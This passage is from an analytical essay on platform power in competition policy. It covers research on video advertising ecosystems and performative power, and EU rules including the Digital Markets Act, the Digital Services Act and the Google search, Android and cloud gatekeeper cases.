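Sally Broughton Micova and Sabine Jacques, of the University of East Anglia, tried to answer this objection in *Platform power in the video advertising ecosystem* (2020). They acknowledge that van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell's approach may seem to open a "pandora's box" that no regulator could assess. They propose to set the boundary of a case with a theory of harm, which in competition law is an account of how a company's conduct could hurt people. Lawyers normally define the market separately, but Broughton Micova and Jacques use the theory of harm to decide what belongs in the case.

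Broughton Micova and Jacques's theory concerns the loss of mass media that depend on advertising. Broadcasters pay for news and entertainment partly by selling advertisements. If platforms have an unfair advantage in selling video advertising, broadcasters may have less to spend on programs, and citizens may lose sources of information and shared culture. The ecosystem therefore includes everyone who supplies video to audiences or trades the advertising around it: advertisers, the media agencies that buy for them, broadcasters, publishers, platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, and the companies that run the trading systems. Broughton Micova and Jacques did not assume that platforms had caused broadcasters' weak revenues, or that television and online advertising were separate markets.

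The researchers held 26 interviews with 36 people between August and October 2018, covering Belgium, France, Italy and the UK. Most of them made decisions about buying or selling advertising, but three interviews were with outsiders, including a regulator. The researchers also compared the four countries' rules on matters such as data protection, tax and media pluralism. They grouped the interview answers by theme and kept a sub-theme only if it appeared in at least two transcripts.

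They found two systemic sources of power. One was an advantage in relationships, because large companies that work across borders can spend heavily on personal ties with advertisers and on teaching agencies to use their products. An interviewee from a platform described small teams that taught automated buying inside all the agencies. A national broadcaster, by contrast, had two people travelling around to explain its new targeted television advertising.

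The other was what they call an opacity bias. Agencies have long earned money from discounts and rebates. Audited audience figures and financial reporting make these deals fairly visible in television, but automated online ad trading is much harder to see into, and several agencies admitted that they often earn high margins on it. An agency may therefore have a reason to recommend online advertising even when television would suit the client as well. France was a partial exception because its Sapin Law, in force since 1993 and later extended to online advertising, gives advertisers details of prices and other conditions. This is the study's most useful comparison because it suggests that legislation can weaken the incentive without breaking up any company.

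Broughton Micova and Jacques also followed van Dijck and colleagues' suggestion to look for nodes of power. They found three places where control of data seemed to matter and listed what a regulator should find out about each.

| Node | What happens there | Who seemed to have power | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Platforms use personal data to show an advertisement to a particular person | Mainly Google, through its tools for buying advertising | Who owns the tools, how much of the trade they handle, and whether buyers and sellers have alternatives |
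| Planning | Agencies use data from past campaigns to decide where to advertise | Large media agencies | Where personal data become anonymous, and how well the data represent each seller |
| Metrics | Companies measure whether the advertising worked | Companies that hold the data or set the measures | Who defined the measures, and who can check them |

The targeting node shows why a list of markets might mislead. Agencies could avoid YouTube but found it hard to avoid Google's tools for buying advertising on many other sites. Eight people complained of "walled gardens", in which a company keeps personal data inside its own systems. Interviewees from the platforms replied that privacy law requires this. Broughton Micova and Jacques accept that the practice may be fully justified but still regard it as a source of power. They also found power outside the platforms. Agencies could combine audience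 data with records of past spending, and broadcasters were starting to build their own walled gardens.

The study shows that investigating an ecosystem can produce specific questions for a regulator, but it cannot show how much power anyone has. The researchers interviewed people with commercial interests in the answers and did not measure how much advertising moved from television to platforms because of unfair advantages. They also assumed that citizens had lost something and did not test whether this was true. They recruited only three platform companies and could not persuade all the major ones to take part, so the account of the most powerful companies relies heavily on their customers and competitors. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, funded the original work.

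Broughton Micova and Jacques finished the interviews eight months before "Reframing platform power" appeared, and first described their subject as a "playing field" for advertising. They later reanalyzed the material using the paper's concepts. This is a reasonable way to develop a method but a weak test of it, because the concepts played no part in the design of the interviews.

Broughton Micova and Jacques's solution to the boundary problem is also incomplete. They note that a theory of harm about jobs in the creative industries would have brought in independent producers and rights holders. Someone must therefore choose the harm, and that choice determines which companies face scrutiny. Market definition also involves judgement, but it has a test for when to stop adding products.

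### Measuring influence and tracing dependence

Computer scientists have proposed a way to measure a platform's power without defining a market. In *Performative Power* (2022), Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner define a platform's performative power as the largest average change in people's behavior that it could cause by changing its algorithm. Suppose a search engine swapped two results and 30 of every 100 people clicked on a different link as a result. If a changed click counts as one and an unchanged click as zero, the average effect is 0.3. That is the search engine's performative power unless another change it could make would have a larger average effect.

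Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt applied this to online search in *An engine not a camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, imitating a change to the ranking algorithm, and the researchers recorded how their clicks changed. Because the order was random, they could separate the effect of a result's position from that of its relevance, which was disputed in the Google Shopping case. They found that position had a large effect. Their method measures this effect numerically, while Broughton Micova and Jacques relied on accounts from interviews, but it covers much less. For example, a search engine that sends people to better information could have the same score as one that sends them to its own shops.

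Van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell have also revised their approach. In *Introduction to the special issue on Locating and theorising platform power* (2024), Nieborg, Poell and colleagues, including van Dijck, object to "monolithic" accounts in which platform companies are simply all-powerful. They treat power as arising from unequal relations of dependence, rather than as something a company owns. A new platform needs to keep all its users and complementors happy, while a very large one can favor the groups it values most. On this view, researchers should ask where a particular relation forms and how the platform organizes it.

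This develops the 2019 idea of patterns of dependency and partly accommodates Petit and Barnett, because a company can be strong in one relation and weak in another. It also gives researchers a practical starting point, which is one service and the people who rely on it. But a competition authority may find it harder to use. An authority can fine a company for what it did, whereas dependence may have developed over years through the choices of many people.

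The special issue includes evidence for both the reach and the limits of platform power. Colin Crawford studied Matter, a technical standard for smart-home devices, and argues that Google, Samsung, Apple and Amazon strengthened their control of the market by cooperating on it. Eliska Drapalova and Kai Wegrich compared almost a hundred regulations, many of them local, on ride-hailing and apartment-sharing in Europe. Nieborg and colleagues report that this study found platforms such as Uber and Airbnb to be less disruptive than people had assumed, and that the platforms' influence over local rules declined between 2019 and 2022. However, a city has much more control over local taxis and holiday rentals than over an app store or a search engine.

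## How far EU law has moved in the article's direction

In April 2019, shortly before van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell published their article, the European Commission released *Competition Policy for the Digital Era*, a report it had commissioned from the economist Jacques Crémer, the computer scientist Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and the lawyer Heike Schweitzer. Van Dijck and her colleagues welcomed the report. Because similar ideas were already circulating in Brussels, later laws can resemble the article without having been influenced by it.

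Crémer, de Montjoye and Schweitzer wanted officials to spend less effort on defining markets and more on explaining how a company's conduct could cause harm. They compared a large platform to a regulator because it sets the rules for the businesses that use it, and argued that a dominant platform must not write those rules to protect itself from competition. They would have banned some strategies even where nobody could measure the harm to consumers, unless the company could show clear benefits. But they kept consumer welfare as the standard, thought Article 102 was flexible enough to deal with most of the problems, and did not recommend regulating platforms as public utilities. They shared the article's doubts about market definition but not its proposals on citizens and infrastructure.

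### The Digital Markets Act

In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest platform companies. The rules apply to companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, hold an entrenched and durable position, and run a "core platform service" that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Act presumes that a company meets these criteria if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The company can contest the presumption, but not by arguing about market definition or the efficiency of its conduct. After an investigation, the Commission can also designate a company below these thresholds.

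The ten kinds of core platform service include search engines, app stores, social networks, operating systems, online advertising and cloud computing. The list is close to the article's infrastructural platform services, though payment and log-in services have no category of their own. It leads to far fewer designations than the about seventy services the article counts. The European Commission's decision on Google Search, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), lists eight designated services for Alphabet: Search, Play, Maps, Shopping, YouTube, Android, Chrome and online advertising.

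A gatekeeper has six months to comply with a fixed set of duties. If it breaks one, the Commission does not have to define a market, establish dominance or show that anyone suffered harm. These duties cover three of the four sources of unfair advantage that van Dijck and colleagues named.

| Source of advantage in the article | Nearest duty in the DMA |
|---|---|
| Deciding who gets access | A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above similar ones, and must let businesses tell customers about offers elsewhere |
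| Locking users in | Users must be able to remove most pre-installed apps and take their data to another service |
| Subsidizing one service with income from another | None |
| Combining data that rivals hold only in part | A gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from different services |

In 2025 the Commission enforced the rule on combining data against Meta, which had made Facebook and Instagram users in the EU choose between paying a subscription and letting the company combine their data for advertising. The €200 million fine was one of two DMA fines that preceded Google's, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026).

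The DMA's aims, contestability and fairness, differ from the article's. Contestability means that rivals have a realistic chance of challenging a gatekeeper. Fairness concerns the bargain between a gatekeeper and the businesses that depend on it. Neither aim covers people as pupils or voters. The Commission also designates companies one at a time, and the preamble's mention of control over "whole platform ecosystems" refers to the services around a single gatekeeper. Van Dijck and colleagues were also interested in arrangements between companies, such as Facebook's data sharing with Microsoft and Amazon. The DMA may cover one company's part in such a deal, but the Commission cannot designate the partnership itself.

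### Citizens and their data

The Digital Services Act (DSA), also adopted in 2022, comes closer to the article's concern with citizen wellbeing. At least once a year, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks that their design and use create for society, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A search engine whose results mislead voters could therefore be in breach even if it is free, popular and has plenty of competitors.

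The DSA leaves much of the judgement to the companies, which write the first assessment of their own risks. It is also hard to say how much damage to public debate is too much. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and researchers' access to data, where breaches are easier to prove than harm to an election.

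The article's main example, Google's education software in schools, falls largely outside the DSA. The DSA's risk duties apply to search engines and to services that spread users' content to the public, whereas schools use Google's software privately. A separate directive on platform work, adopted in 2024, covers delivery couriers and drivers. European law now protects people in more of their roles than it did in 2019, but still mostly through a separate law for each role, an approach that "Reframing platform power" criticised.

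*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* connected two of these laws. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop requiring users to accept, as a condition of use, that it would combine their data from Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites, including those with its like button. The authority called the requirement an abuse of dominance, relying partly on the GDPR. Facebook objected that only data protection authorities could enforce the GDPR.

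In July 2023 the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR when it needs to do so to decide whether a company abused its dominance. The authority must cooperate with the data protection regulators and cannot contradict their decisions. The Court also said that users of a dominant network can give valid consent, but the company must prove they gave it freely, and its dominance is an important factor in judging this. Users must be able to refuse unnecessary data uses without having to leave the service, though the company may charge an appropriate fee if necessary.

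The ruling partly answers a question that van Dijck and colleagues left open, which is who prevails when two bodies of law overlap. Data protection regulators prevail on the meaning of the GDPR. But a case of this kind still begins with a dominant company in a defined market, so it brings privacy into competition law while keeping the focus on consumers rather than citizens.

### Search ranking from 2017 to 2026

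In 2021 the General Court upheld the whole fine against Google over how it treated its own shopping service in search results, although it rejected the finding that Google had also harmed competition in general search. The Court of Justice confirmed the fine in its final judgment in 2024, but stressed that a dominant company does not break Article 102 merely by favoring its own service. The Commission had to show why the practice was abusive in this case, for instance because comparison sites depended on search traffic that they could not easily replace.

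The DMA imposes that ban on gatekeepers. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking it and €430 million for stopping app developers from directing Google Play users to cheaper offers elsewhere. It gave the company 60 days to end both practices. The second fine concerns the terms a platform sets for its complementors, another concern raised in the 2019 article.

The search decision covers nine services: shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, Google Maps, translation, sports results and games. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) describes the test the Commission used. The test is met when Google offers something distinct from its search engine and displays it in or beside the results, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own service better than theirs.

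It is hard to decide when a box on a results page becomes a distinct service. The Commission started from the legal definition of a search engine, which in principle searches all websites. A box that lets people filter and compare flights to book one does something else, as does a box for playing solitaire. The sports results did not fit the definition for another reason, which is that Google fills them mainly with data licensed from selected suppliers. Officials still had to draw boundaries around products, even though they did not need to define a market for solitaire. The finding does not cover AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its results.

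Comparison shopping is on the list again, nine years after the Commission ordered Google to give rivals equal treatment. This is some evidence that the order did not settle the matter. It does not prove that Google ignored the order, since the company had changed its display and the DMA imposes a stricter rule.

The new procedure was faster than the old one but missed the DMA's 12-month target. The European Commission opened the search case 18 days after Google's duties took effect and reached a decision in 28 months, whereas the Shopping decision took more than six years from the opening of proceedings. Rijo puts the search fine at only 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover. The daily penalties are a greater threat because, according to Xinhua, the Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance. Based on Rijo's figure, that is up to roughly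 €48 million a day, so ten days could cost more than the fine.

Google introduced a new European layout on 8 September, within the 60 days. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that a specialized search engine now appears at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants, without features such as real-time prices. Mehta (2026) reports in *Google Search is being forced to change* that rivals such as Booking.com and Expedia can appear above Google's own service.

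Google called this the largest fall in quality in the search engine's history and said it would help intermediaries at the expense of local businesses. Stanciuc points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google. But the concern about local businesses is plausible, because treating platforms equally does not necessarily help the businesses that depend on them. A small hotel, for example, may lose direct bookings and have to pay commission to Booking.com, which is itself a gatekeeper.

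The new layout achieves part of what van Dijck and colleagues wanted from a firewall around Google Search, because it limits how Google can use its ranking to promote its other services. But it does not separate search from advertising, Google's algorithm still decides the order of results, and the supervisor is the Commission rather than a new independent body.

In another order from the same month, the Commission told Google to share search data with other search engines and open Android to rival AI services. Sharing data is meant to help competitors challenge Google's near-monopoly, whereas the firewall would have let Google keep it under supervision. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports that Google said on 29 September that it had appealed. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) gives Google's main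 objections, which are that Android is already open and that people have not knowingly agreed to the sharing of their searches. Google has an obvious interest in keeping the data, but the privacy problem is real. Van Dijck and colleagues wanted competition and privacy law to work together, but this competition remedy may make privacy harder to protect.

### What the appeals say about fines

The final judgment in the Android case came on 2 July 2026, eight years after the original decision. The Court of Justice upheld the General Court's 2022 ruling, which had rejected the finding about Google's payments for exclusive pre-installation and cut the fine by about 5%, to €4.125 billion. Agustín Reyna, who heads the consumer organization BEUC, welcomed the judgment and told the Associated Press that Europe needs more rules like the DMA to "nip unfair practices in the bud".

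"Reframing platform power" opens with the €1.49 billion fine that the Commission imposed on Google in March 2019. The fine was for contracts that restricted rival search advertising on other websites, terms that Google had dropped in 2016. The General Court annulled the decision in September 2024 because the Commission had not considered all the relevant circumstances when it assessed how long the contracts lasted.

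These cases support the article's doubts about relying on *ex post* fines, but Google changed some of its conduct during the eight years of appeals, since an appeal does not automatically suspend an order. While the Android case was in court, Google began licensing its apps separately in Europe and later offered people setting up a phone a choice of search engines. The more serious delay often comes earlier, while officials investigate and rivals lose customers. Courts also need time to catch errors, and in the advertising case the judges found a serious mistake. A fixed duty shortens a case partly by removing arguments a company could have used in its defense, some of which may be good.

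The DMA has supplemented the older Article 102 rather than replacing it. In September 2025, the Commission used Article 102 to fine Google €2.95 billion for favoring its own advertising technology.

### Two complaints about the DMA

In 2024, Nieborg and colleagues saw some of their own concerns in the DMA. They recognized its attention to dependence and the way it separates a company from the individual services it runs, a distinction they had explored in 2019. But they thought its "strong market-oriented imprint" might be its weakness, particularly for people who want to limit power outside markets. They also criticized the Act for concentrating on companies that are already very powerful, which leaves regulators reacting to new technologies and platforms, and noted that it applies only in the EU.

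The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group generally skeptical of intervention in technology markets, has nearly the opposite complaint. Its scholars argue that laws like the DMA abandon consumer welfare and shift income from large platforms to their competitors and business users, whether or not the public benefits. The Act's preamble supports the point about consumer welfare. It describes the aim as "complementary to, but different from" that of competition law and says the rules apply regardless of a practice's effect on competition in a given market. A gatekeeper cannot escape the ban on self-preferencing by showing that people prefer its service.

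Google's new search page could become a good test of the second part. The Center's criticism would be much stronger if independent researchers found that Europeans took longer to find a flight and paid no less for it. If new comparison services grew and prices fell, consumers would have benefited from the rule, even though it didn't require proof that they would.

The two complaints are compatible. The DMA has moved away from consumer welfare, but mainly towards the interests of businesses that use platforms, which also matter in the article as complementors. A law can be fair to every app developer without addressing whether a school should depend on Google.

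### Cloud computing and AI

Cloud computing is the clearest case in which the Commission is extending the DMA towards infrastructure. In November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, and began to examine whether the Act's duties suit cloud services. Its preliminary view in June 2026 was that both should be gatekeepers, according to a Chinese business news item, TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*. Neither met the numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on their position as the EU's two largest cloud services, the cost of switching, and customers' dependence on them. It also found that AI tools had become a decisive factor when businesses chose a cloud provider, and that Amazon and Microsoft kept much of the resulting growth within their own ecosystems. Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) reported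 a draft decision, but the designation was still pending on 6 December, according to Pritchard's *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (2026).

This reasoning is close to the article's account of infrastructure, because it starts from what other organizations cannot easily do without. Dieuwertje Luitse, a media scholar in Amsterdam, applied the same idea to AI in a 2024 paper in the special issue that Nieborg and colleagues edited. It traces platform power over AI to the development of cloud infrastructure. An AI developer may rent a cloud company's chips, build with its software and sell the model through its marketplace. Each step can make it harder to switch to another provider. The DMA's rules on switching and data portability could help the developer more than its rules on ranking. The switching and portability rules would do less about the partnerships in which Amazon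 and Microsoft invest in AI companies that are also their cloud customers, since the Commission would still designate each cloud provider separately.
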